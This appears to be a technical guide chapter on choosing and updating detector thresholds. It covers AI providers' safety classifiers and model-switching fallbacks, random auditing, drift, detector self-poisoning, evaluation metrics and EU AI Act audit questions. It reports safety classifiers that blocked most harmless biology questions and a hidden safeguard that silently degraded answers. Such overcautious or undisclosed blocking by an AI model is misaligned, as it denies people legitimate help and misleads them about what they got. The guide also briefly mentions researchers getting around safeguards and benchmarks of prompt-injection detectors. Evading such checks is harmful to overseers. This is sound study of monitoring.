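OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says that with some GPT-5.6 models, users see a message when a flagged request about cybersecurity or biology is going through an additional automated check. During the check, the user may be able to retry with a faster but less capable model. If the check finds no problem, the answer continues. Otherwise, the user learns that the content can't be shown.

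A false alarm here usually delays the user, and some people will be delayed often. If an account sends many requests that the system classifies as risky, checks may run temporarily on everything it sends to the affected models, whatever the subject. A security researcher could then have to wait for extra checks while planning a holiday.

### Sending flagged requests to another model

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Anthropic called this a far better experience than a refusal and reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

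The milder fallback made it easier to flag more requests. Anthropic deliberately tuned the classifiers to catch requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this margin as much larger than in any of its earlier launches. After outside researchers found a way around the safeguards, the company added a classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that this classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

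It is hard to tell how many legitimate users this affected, because the figure of less than 5% includes correct flags as well as false alarms. It also counts sessions, so it isn't comparable with the cascade's 0.05% of traffic. If each session contained 20 requests and flags were independent, switches in 5% of sessions would mean flags on about 0.26% of requests.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many would be harmless. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about acceptable questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests, and that people asking about symptoms or laboratory results should see far fewer of them. If the new classifier still catches the requests it should, around 85% of the earlier switches were unnecessary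 by the company's current standard. Anthropic says it checked that harmful and dual-use research requests still generally trigger the classifier, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from tolerating more misses.

OpenAI has used the same fallback for cybersecurity, rerouting suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate work. The company expects rerouting to affect a very small part of its traffic but doesn't give a percentage. People whose work resembles an attack can verify their identity to regain access to the stronger model. Verification moves these users into a group with its own rules, so the company doesn't have to raise the threshold for everyone.

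Independent tests of Fable 5 give some idea of how much performance drops when a flag switches the response to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the loss. Refusals lowered scores far more. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

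Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that with the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, a switched conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The original request may then trigger another switch if it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so users may get a flag for something they never typed. For a few categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for a request even if it is blocked before any output. It says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories.

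Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the message or send it to the weaker model. This is Horvitz's option of asking the user, and it suits someone who would rather rewrite a question than get a weaker answer.

### When nobody tells the user

Fable 5 initially had another safeguard that users couldn't see. It restricted some help with developing advanced language models, and an affected answer could look like an ordinary model mistake. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to WinBuzzer (2026). AI researchers and safety specialists objected almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reported the day after the launch that the company had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the safeguard visible.

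People complained despite the low rate, partly because the restriction affected a particular group. WinBuzzer points out that these users were often testing the model's abilities or building products that depended on reliable answers. The change was hidden, so it could spoil an experiment without their knowing. An average over all traffic obscures this effect on one group, just as an average false-alarm rate obscures how often Swahili speakers are wrongly flagged.

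Paying ChatGPT users also objected when OpenAI began moving emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a different model. Some accused the company of switching models secretly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. For the additional checks on GPT-5.6, OpenAI now promises that the retry option won't switch models without telling the user.

A false alarm does more harm when the system doesn't tell the user about it. Without a notice, the user doesn't know to reword the request, use another product or report the error, and may rely on a worse answer. The team also loses the reports that would have shown which harmless requests its detector flags.

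### Choosing what the user sees

The main fallbacks differ in what they take from a user after a false alarm and in how much they help after a correct flag:

| Fallback | Cost of a false alarm | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | A wrong answer could do serious harm | People with a legitimate need get nothing |
| Hedge | The user reads a warning | The user can check the answer elsewhere | People may ignore frequent warnings |
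| Ask a clarifying question | The user spends time replying | The reply can settle the doubt | The user may not know the answer |
| Switch models | The answer may be slower or worse | The other model handles the input more safely | The other model may find it just as unfamiliar |
| Silently withhold a suggestion | The user loses some optional help | The user didn't ask for it and can easily do without it | The user may have to do the work by hand |

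A milder fallback justifies a lower threshold only if it reduces the disruption from a false alarm by a larger factor than it reduces the benefit of a correct flag. Suppose a warning disrupts the user a tenth as much as a refusal. If it prevents half as much harm, the ratio of disruption to benefit falls to a fifth of its previous value, and the toy detector's threshold should fall by 0.8. If people rarely act on the warning and it prevents only a twentieth as much harm, the ratio doubles and the threshold should rise by 0.35. For the child's dose of medicine, a sentence advising the parent to check with a pharmacist may be too weak if the wrong number is still on the screen.

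A clarifying question works well when the input is unclear or incomplete. For example, the dog-breed app can ask for a photo with the whole animal in view. But if the animal is a fox, the app may still name a dog breed when given a better photo, so it also needs to be able to say that it doesn't recognise the animal.

Switching to a weaker model makes sense for Anthropic and OpenAI because they want to limit what a possibly dangerous user can learn. The concern with an unfamiliar input is that the first model may be wrong, and a weaker model is unlikely to fix that. A writing aid trained on English that receives Welsh should send the text to a model trained on Welsh. If there isn't one, switching makes the user wait longer for an answer that is still wrong.

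Silently withholding a suggestion seems to disrupt users least, since they see no message and may never know that anything is missing. It suits an aid that offers the next few words of a sentence, because the writer can type them instead. It may work less well when users depend on the suggestions, which is apparently why Kocielnik and colleagues' users gave a lower rating to the version that missed meeting requests. A team can check which case applies by showing some suggestions that the detector would have withheld. If users accept most of them and save time, the threshold is too low even if nobody has complained.

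## Updating the threshold after deployment

Once a system is in use, reviewers can count its false alarms but not its misses, because they normally see only flagged inputs.

The hospital network has 10,000 scans a day and time to review 500. At a threshold of 1.7, its radiologists find about 62 unfamiliar scans a day. They would find that many if there were 100 unfamiliar scans, of which the toy detector would miss 38. They would also find that many if there were about 255 scans of some other disease whose scores have a mean of 1 instead of 2, of which the detector would miss 193. The radiologists' queue would look almost the same in both cases.

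### Checking unflagged inputs at random

The network can find out which case it is in by also sending radiologists a random sample of unflagged scans. If each unflagged scan has a probability *p* of being sampled, each miss the radiologists find stands for 1/*p* misses.

With *p* at 1%, the network would check about 95 unflagged scans a day, taking about a fifth of its review time. If the checks find 11 unfamiliar scans in a month, the detector has missed an estimated 1,100. The 95% interval is wide, from about 550 to 1,970, because 11 is a small count.

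Only about one in 250 checked scans would be unfamiliar, so radiologists might overlook some of them, as people do with other rare targets. Mixing the checks into the ordinary queue without marking them at least stops radiologists from treating the checks as a formality.

The probability of a check can differ between scans. The network could check more of the scans that score just below the threshold, as long as it weights each checked scan by its own 1/*p*. But every unflagged scan needs some chance of being checked. If scans with very low scores have no chance, the checks will never find the misses among them.

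Checks can also happen after the system has acted. A robotaxi company can label random frames from the day's recordings, and the dog-breed app's developers can review a sample of photos that users have agreed to share. These checks come too late to prevent harm from the misses they find, but they give the same estimate of the miss rate.

### Raising the threshold as evidence accumulates

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, built an algorithm around such checks. Their example is also a classifier for Alzheimer's disease that receives scans of other diseases. The algorithm aims to keep the miss rate below a limit, 5% in their experiments, while flagging as few familiar inputs as possible. It works as follows:

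1. At first, the threshold is so low that every input goes to an expert.
2. Once the threshold has risen, experts see every flagged input and a random sample of the others. In the experiments, *p* was 20%.
3. An unfamiliar input that the detector flagged counts once. One that a random check found counts 1/*p* times, which here means five times.
4. For each possible threshold, the algorithm uses these weighted examples to estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs that would go unflagged.
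5. It adds a safety margin to each estimate and chooses the highest threshold at which the total is no more than 5%. If there is no such threshold, experts go on seeing everything.

Suppose the threshold has stayed the same for a while, and experts have found 95 unfamiliar inputs among the flagged ones and one more through a random check. The one from the random check has a weight of 5, so the weighted total is 100 and the estimated miss rate is 5%. Without the weights, the estimate would be about 1%.

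The safety margin is an upper confidence bound that must hold for every threshold at all times. If the algorithm checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each input, the miss rate would eventually look too low by chance, and the threshold would rise too far. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use a wider margin, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of unfamiliar inputs found so far.

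Tests of the algorithm used artificial scores and photographs, some with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection. With the usual threshold, which lets 95% of familiar inputs through, the miss rate far exceeded the 5% limit. The algorithm stayed within the limit, and its threshold gradually approached the best one available. A version without the safety margin exceeded the limit.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly cover these experiments. The proven margin was too wide to be practical, so the researchers used a formula of the same form with smaller constants, which they chose by simulating coin tosses.

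Even after the threshold settles, the method requires many reviews. To miss only 5% of unfamiliar scans, the toy detector has to flag 36% of familiar ones. If the network's radiologists also checked 20% of the remaining scans, they would read almost half of the 10,000 scans that arrive each day. Checking 2% instead would reduce this to about 3,800. But each miss the checks found would then count 50 times, which makes the estimate less stable. By the researchers' formula, the network would need roughly three times as many unfamiliar scans to get an equally narrow margin.

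### Why rare inputs make learning slow

The table shows how long the algorithm took on artificial scores, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the number of inputs before the miss rate came within 2.5 percentage points of the 5% limit. Until then, the threshold was lower than it needed to be and caused extra false alarms.

| Base rate | Inputs before the first usable threshold | Inputs before the miss rate was close to the limit |
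|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 37,534 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 32,473 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 17,312 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 6,500 |

In every row, the first usable threshold came after about 354 unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs don't narrow the margin, so the wait depends on how often unfamiliar ones arrive.

At a base rate of 1%, experts would have to read about 35,400 inputs before the detector could let any through. The hospital network receives that many scans in three and a half days, but reading them in that time would take about 200 radiologists. At 500 reviews a day, reading them would take 71 days. A single hospital with 100 scans a day would need almost a year to receive that many.

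A team that can't wait that long could start with a threshold set on familiar inputs and use random checks to correct it. The miss rate then has no guaranteed limit until the team has collected enough evidence.

### When the unfamiliar inputs change

The algorithm's guarantee also assumes that the mix of unfamiliar inputs stays the same. A change in the base rate or in the familiar inputs affects the number of flags but not the miss rate at a given threshold. A new disease can change the miss rate, but the change would take a long time to show among thousands of older examples.

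Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore tried estimating the miss rate from only the latest 5,000 or 10,000 unfamiliar inputs that experts had identified. If the estimate minus the margin exceeds the limit, the system treats the unfamiliar inputs as having changed. It can then discard its old examples and send every input to experts again.

With the shorter window, the system detected changes sooner, but the margin stayed wider, so it kept flagging more familiar inputs than necessary. Both windows are long for a hospital. With 100 unfamiliar scans a day, the network would need at least 50 days to fill the shorter one. With any window, the miss rate can exceed the limit until the system detects the change.

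In *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) update both the score and the threshold. Each time experts have found enough new unfamiliar inputs (100 at first and up to 1,000 later), the system trains a small network to separate them from familiar ones. It then sets a threshold for the new score with the method described above, but uses a wider margin because the margin has to hold for every score the system has used.

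At first, this made the system flag more familiar inputs than a system with a fixed score, but it soon caught up. While the unfamiliar inputs stayed the same, it ended up flagging fewer familiar inputs than the fixed-score system could have with any threshold that met the same limit on misses.

A score learned from one kind of unfamiliar input may be worse at detecting the next. In one test, the unfamiliar inputs switched from pictures of places to small photographs from 100 classes. At first, the learned score exceeded the miss limit by more than the fixed score did, but it recovered quickly. Yamada and colleagues offer no guarantee for streams that change, and they assume that experts never mislabel an input. They also tested only new kinds of content, so their results don't show how well the method would handle noise or a change in resolution.

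### What doctors can do with 5% of the images

Few hospitals could have doctors check a fifth of all unflagged scans. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which doctors see at most 5% of all images. The method estimates where the scores divide into a familiar and an unfamiliar group, then sends doctors images just on the familiar side of that boundary. It stores the images doctors have identified, and raises a new image's score if it looks more like the confirmed unfamiliar images or lowers it if it looks more like the familiar ones.

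Ye and colleagues added this method to OODD, a detector that already adjusts itself to incoming images without anyone's help. On four collections of medical images, it reduced the average FPR95 from 72.6% to 60.3%. They also tried choosing the images for review at random and using the verdicts in the same way:

| Images | FPR95 without verdicts | Verdicts on random images | Verdicts near the boundary |
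|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 85.4% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin diseases (SD-198) | 75.7% | 82.0% | 73.7% |
| Bowel tissue (NCT-CRC) | 51.3% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| Breast tissue (BreakHis) | 78.1% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Average | 72.6% | 62.5% | 60.3% |

Most of the improvement came from two of the four collections. Random selection achieved about four-fifths of the average gain and did better on bowel tissue, but worsened results on skin diseases and breast tissue.

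Random checks also let a team estimate the miss rate, an advantage that FPR95 doesn't reflect. Checking only scans near the boundary would miss a stroke scan that the detector scores as clearly familiar. A hospital that can check only a few scans should therefore choose at least some of them at random, even if checking doubtful cases improves the detector more.

The improved detector still missed 60% of unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The collections' own labels stood in for doctors' answers, so the simulated doctors were always available and never made a mistake. The method also doesn't determine where a hospital should set its threshold. Ye and colleagues could calculate FPR95 because they had the correct label for every image, which a hospital doesn't have.

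### When familiar inputs drift

Familiar inputs change too. A new scanner or an older group of patients can raise the scores of ordinary scans, and a fixed threshold then produces more false alarms. If the scores of familiar scans in the hospital network rose by only a third of a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 1.7 would nearly double, from 4.5% to 8.6%. The radiologists would receive more than 900 flags a day, but they have time for only 500.

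*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an increase of about this size. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and covers 96 combinations of models and data, including images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a false-alarm rate of 10% produced an average rate of 19.4% on later familiar data, which varied more than the training data.

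Thresholds set on held-back examples of the later data gave 10.0%, so some of the increase may come from calibrating on training examples, which a team should avoid anyway. The result doesn't show how quickly a properly calibrated threshold would go out of date.

Where reviewers see every flag, they can notice a rise in false alarms much more easily than a rise in misses. The network expects about 440 false alarms a day, so it would notice a doubling within a day or two. If misses doubled, random checks at 1% would find about 23 a month instead of 11.

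The team can use the same reviews to set a new threshold. It can take recent inputs that reviewers have confirmed as familiar, weight those from random checks by 1/*p*, and set the threshold at the quantile that matches its target false-alarm rate. Using only flagged inputs would make the threshold far too high, because they have the highest scores.

### Detectors that learn from unchecked decisions

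Verdicts take time and money, so some detectors adapt without them. One type collects the highest-scoring inputs from each batch, treats them as unfamiliar, and raises the scores of new inputs that resemble them.

If a batch contains only familiar inputs, the detector adds some of those. Similar familiar inputs then score higher, so more of them enter the collection. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning. If *w* is the share of the collection that is wrong, the share of wrong inputs among the next additions was roughly

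0.05 + 0.95*w*

The collection keeps getting worse until this equals *w*, which happens only when *w* = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1, meaning every example is wrong. In the tests, more than 90% of the examples became wrong when unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts.

AUROC fell most in conditions that many deployed systems face, where unfamiliar inputs make up at most 10% of the total and come in bursts. The average drop was 16 percentage points, and 11 in a repeat with new random seeds. When only 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, the detector got worse in all 96 combinations. Detectors that instead collected inputs presumed to be familiar lost only about three points.

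Balachandran stopped the cycle by comparing each candidate with a fixed set of known familiar inputs instead of with the growing collection. The share of wrong examples then stayed at or below about 11% in the main tests. Detection still didn't improve, so on this evidence a team without reviewers might do better to leave its detector unchanged. The numbers in the formula depend on the data and on how the detector chooses its additions, so each team would have to measure them for its own system.

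### Two explanations for the same scores

Could a team recalibrate the threshold from the scores alone, without any verdicts? Balachandran's "two-world" theorem shows that this has an unavoidable cost. Suppose a threshold normally flags 10% of familiar inputs, but now 145 of every 1,000 inputs score above it. There are two possible explanations:

- All 1,000 inputs are familiar, and harmless drift has raised some of their scores.
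- Only 950 are familiar, and 95 of those score above the threshold as usual. The other 50 are unfamiliar inputs whose scores look just like those of the most unusual familiar ones.

The scores can be identical in both cases, so any method that uses only scores must respond the same way to both. To keep false alarms at 10% if drift is the explanation, it can flag only 100 of the 145 high-scoring inputs. If the 50 inputs are unfamiliar, it will then catch only about 69% of them. Keeping the old threshold would catch all 50, but the false-alarm rate would be 14.5% if drift is the explanation.

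An expert can tell which explanation is correct by reviewing 20 of the 145 inputs, because none will be unfamiliar if the first is correct and about seven will be if the second is.

Balachandran also proposes a method of recalibrating without verdicts that accepts this drawback. The method estimates how many recent inputs might be unfamiliar and allows for them when setting the threshold. In 1,695 tests where drift had raised the false-alarm rate, it always brought the rate below the 10% limit, to an average of 4.2%. But it typically caught only about two-thirds as many unfamiliar inputs as a threshold set with correct labels. The estimate also relies on an assumption that nobody can check without labels. In a more cautious version, the organisation states in advance the largest share of unfamiliar inputs that the system must handle.

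### A routine for changing the threshold

For each input, the team should record the score, the threshold at the time, the versions of the model and the detector, and whether the detector flagged it. It should also record the scanner, clinic or language, the reviewer's verdict if there was one, and the probability *p* that the input would be chosen for a check. The team needs *p* to work out how many misses each miss found in a check represents. If privacy rules allow, the team should also keep the inputs, because a new detector will score them differently.

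The team should recalibrate after any change to the model, the detector or the equipment that produces the inputs, and at regular intervals in between. It should also act when one of these signs appears:

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More flags, and nearly all the extra ones are false | Familiar inputs have drifted | Recalibrate on recent inputs that reviewers have confirmed as familiar |
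| More flags, and a larger share are right | More unfamiliar inputs are arriving | Find more reviewers and consider a lower threshold |
| About as many flags as before, but random checks find more misses | A new kind of unfamiliar input gets low scores | Lower the threshold if reviewers have time, then improve the detector |
| A self-updating detector does worse than a frozen copy on the same checked inputs | Self-poisoning | Go back to the frozen copy |
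| Random checks find nothing for months | There are few misses, too few checks or careless reviewers | Add some known unfamiliar inputs to the queue |

When the cause of a surge in flagged inputs is unclear, the team should get verdicts on a random sample of recent high-scoring inputs before it raises the threshold. If the team raises the threshold just because the queue is too long, it treats every surge as harmless drift, even though new diseases will cause some of them.

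The rules on who may change the threshold should also differ for raising and lowering it. In the hospital, a radiologist on duty could be allowed to lower it, since the main drawback is more reading. Raising it should require evidence from random checks and approval from someone responsible for patient safety, because a manager who answers only for the reading budget has a reason to raise it too far. An automatic method such as Vishwakarma and colleagues' can make small changes within a range that the person responsible for patient safety has approved.

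Lowering the threshold isn't always the cautious choice. In a robotaxi fleet during a blackout, it would lengthen the queue for remote operators, so the company should decide beforehand which changes the staff on duty can make while cars are moving. For the dog-breed app, an engineer can try a new threshold on a small share of users and reverse the change the same day if those users start to abandon their photos.

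## Checking whether a threshold is justified

A hospital that buys a detector, or a regulator who inspects one, usually sees a summary of the supplier's tests rather than the daily records a team would use to recalibrate. The summary will probably include an AUROC, which can't show whether the threshold is right.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector catches, averaged with equal weight over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. If a product can tolerate at most 1% false alarms, 99% of the weight in that average falls on settings the product can't use.

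Suppose a supplier offers an alternative to the toy detector. It scores 60% of unfamiliar inputs higher than any familiar input, but the scores of the other 40% have the same distribution as those of familiar inputs. Its AUROC is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, and at a false-alarm rate *f* it misses 0.4(1 − *f*) of unfamiliar inputs.

| | Toy detector | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 92% | 80% |
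| Misses at 1% false alarms | 63% | 40% |
| Misses at 5% false alarms | 36% | 38% |
| Misses at 30% false alarms | 7% | 28% |

The alternative misses fewer unfamiliar inputs at any false-alarm rate below about 4.5%. At case B's prices, the dog-breed app could use the alternative with a threshold just above the highest familiar score and reduce its avoidable cost from $36 to $20 per 10,000 photos. The hospital in case A is better off keeping the toy detector, which has an avoidable cost of $94,400 per 10,000 scans. With the alternative, that cost would be at least $198,000, the cost of sending every scan to a radiologist.

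A detector with a higher AUROC is better at every false-alarm rate only if its ROC curve never falls below the other detector's. A buyer therefore needs to see both curves, or at least the miss rates near the false-alarm rate that the fallback can handle.

### One threshold for every kind of unfamiliar input

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticize benchmarks for treating each collection of unfamiliar images as a separate problem. A deployed detector has to use one threshold for all the inputs it receives.

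The miss rates below come from a comparison of two detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a single threshold set to give 5% false alarms. ODIN is Liang and colleagues' image-altering method. SNGP is a network designed to track how far a new image lies from its training examples.

| Unfamiliar images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: misses | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
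| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

A supplier could make ODIN look like the better detector by showing only the first row. It could also choose a new threshold for the house numbers, which would reduce ODIN's miss rate on them to 18.5%. But that threshold would flag 18.5% of familiar images.

Auditors can use reported false-alarm rates to check whether a supplier moved the threshold between tests, because these rates depend only on the familiar inputs and the threshold. If the supplier tests one set of familiar inputs against several unfamiliar collections and reports a different false-alarm rate for each, it has moved the threshold. This always happens with the version of "FPR95" that means the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

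Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on familiar inputs, or on a separate collection of unfamiliar inputs that isn't used in the final test. They tried the second option with CIFAR-100 as the separate collection, setting the threshold where the miss rate equaled the false-alarm rate. ODIN's miss rate on images of house numbers fell to 17%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 19.6%. A threshold chosen by a sound procedure can therefore still send the fallback more inputs than it can handle.

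One proposed measure is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It is the average of the areas under two curves, which show the false positive rate and the false negative rate as the threshold runs from 0 to 1, so lower is better. A detector does better on AUTC when it leaves a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores, because a slightly misplaced threshold then does little harm.

AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. If a detector gives every familiar input 0.4 and every unfamiliar one 0.6, its AUTC is 0.4. Stretching the scale so that the scores become 0.1 and 0.9 reduces AUTC to 0.1, even though the detector separates the inputs no better than before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting the error rates at a fixed threshold alongside AUTC.

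### When the best detector depends on the measure

Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model ignore its instructions. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless prompt. One test mixed 339 attacks with 339 harmless prompts that contained suspicious-looking words. The table compares a simple detector based on word frequencies with DeBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned for the task.

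| | Word frequencies | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| Misses at 1% false alarms | 76.8% | 64.8% |
| Misses at 5% false alarms | 45.5% | 40.0% |
| Misses at 10% false alarms | 24.8% | 35.7% |

The simple detector has the higher AUROC but misses more attacks at the two lower false-alarm rates. These figures are averages over three training runs, and DeBERTa's result at the 1% false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so its lead at that rate may be due to chance. A 1% rate allows only three false alarms among 339 harmless prompts. Another test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allowed no false alarms.

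The type of test mattered even more for LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner. At a 5% false alarm rate, it missed 67% of attacks in a large standard collection, fewer than any of the detectors Akinrele and Gowda built, but it missed 99.7% on the prompts with suspicious-looking words. These figures may be optimistic because Akinrele and Gowda read the miss rates off each collection's own ROC curve, which allows a different threshold for each collection. A deployed scanner would have to use the same threshold for both.

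*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander controlled by a trained AI agent. One of nine faults, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine, began a third of the way through each run. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 87.4%, scores each input by the error in its prediction of the lander's next state. It was also the slowest to raise an alarm, taking an average of 272 of the 334 remaining steps. A detector based on recent patterns in the data had an AUROC of 83.9% and took 49 steps.

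Part of the delay came from the threshold. The slow detector raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest one in a set of fault-free data, while most of the others used a high percentile. A lower threshold would have made that detector faster but also caused more false alarms, so the delays don't show which detector has the better score.

Detection delay can mislead as much as AUROC if the false-alarm rate isn't reported. A detector that flagged 1% of steps at random would take about 96 steps on average to raise an alarm after a fault, which is faster than seven of the eight detectors. A buyer can therefore compare delays fairly only at the same false-alarm rate.

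Mittag and colleagues also found a high AUROC that had little to do with the faults. One detector's AUROC was 90.1% when they compared its scores from before and after each fault. But its scores tended to rise during a flight even without a fault, and the same comparison on fault-free runs gave 81.2%. When they compared faulty and fault-free runs at the same time steps, the AUROC fell to 53.9%, close to chance. An auditor can ask for a similar control test in which nothing is wrong.

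All these results come from one simulated environment and one trained agent, so they are weak evidence about which detector to buy.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI systems in a legal category it calls "high-risk". An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 9, 14 and 15 are the most relevant to a detector's threshold, but none of them specifies an error rate.

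The risk management rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page require providers, the companies that supply the systems, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but the article doesn't define an acceptable level.

The same article requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A threshold here seems to mean a pass mark, such as a miss rate of at most 10%, rather than a detector's cut-off. Because the pass mark must be defined in advance, an auditor can ask for a dated document showing that the provider chose it before seeing the results.

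The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which covers human oversight, says that the people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system in a safe state. The article's closest equivalent to a numerical limit is a rule that, with some exceptions, two people must confirm a remote biometric system's identification before anyone acts on it.

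The article sets no limit on the reviewers' workload. The hospital network could train its radiologists and give them an override button while its queue grew by 2,520 scans a day. An auditor could still argue that this arrangement fails the article's general requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively".

If the supplier sets the threshold and the hospital runs the queue, it may be unclear who has to fix such a problem. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the Act's division of responsibility for automation bias between suppliers and users as asymmetric. A purchase contract can state who monitors the queue and who may change the threshold.

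Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. The version on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which predates the July amendment, requires suppliers to state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify the metrics, so a supplier might try to state only an AUROC. It also suggests backup or fail-safe plans and requires systems that keep learning to control feedback loops, which would include self-poisoning.

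The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the EU AI Act doesn't clearly define the "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it requires. A checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* treats the suitability of accuracy thresholds as a judgement that depends on context, not a yes-or-no test.

No single legal limit would suit both the hospital and the app, because the lowest-cost false-alarm rate was 30% for the hospital and 1.6% for the app. That is a good reason to leave the number open, but doing so lets suppliers choose pass marks that their products already meet. Buyers can prevent this by setting their own limits on both error rates in the contract.

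### Questions for an audit

Safety engineers usually justify such decisions in a safety case, which combines documented evidence with a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues say that independent testers must verify the model before deployment, and that the team must maintain the safety case while the system is in use. The scores of all test inputs, labelled by kind and by group, are the most useful data a supplier can provide, because an auditor can use them to calculate the error rates at any threshold.

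1. What are the error rates at the threshold in use? The supplier should provide the number of false alarms and the number of misses for each kind of unfamiliar input, with 95% intervals, on inputs that nobody used to set the threshold. Small tests prove little. If a detector missed none of 20 stroke scans, its true miss rate could still be as high as 17%.

2. Did the supplier choose the threshold and the pass marks before the final test? A dated test plan would answer this. The results should use the same threshold for every unfamiliar collection, unless the deployed system can also tell which threshold to use, as with class-wise thresholds.

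3. Who gets the false alarms? The evidence is a count of familiar inputs and false alarms for each scanner, clinic, language or other relevant group. Groups with too few inputs for a useful estimate should appear in the table, so that the auditor can see what the supplier hasn't tested.

4. What base rate did the supplier assume? It should give the source, the date and a plausible range, and compare the flag precision it predicted with what reviewers found. At a base rate of 1%, the toy detector with 5% false alarms should have a flag precision of 11%. If reviewers find only 3%, and the false-alarm rate is still 5%, either the base rate is about 0.24% or the detector is missing about 85% of unfamiliar inputs.

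5. What does each error cost, and who decided? The auditor should see the list of costs, the names of the people who approved it and whether they include anyone who speaks for those harmed by misses. If there is no list, the measured curve shows what trade-off the threshold implies. For Feng and colleagues' safety monitor with the Mahalanobis distance, moving from 1% to 2% false alarms at a base rate of 1% would add 99 false alarms per 10,000 conversations and catch about 13 more failures. A team that stays at 1% is implying that catching a failure is worth less than about 7.5 false alarms.

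6. Does the fallback still work during a surge? The evidence is the longest wait in a drill or a replay of a past surge, alongside the time available before harm occurs.

7. How many unflagged inputs has anyone checked? The evidence is the record of random checks and the misses they found. Finding no misses in 100 checks is weak evidence. At a base rate of 1%, that would happen 37% of the time even if the detector had caught nothing.
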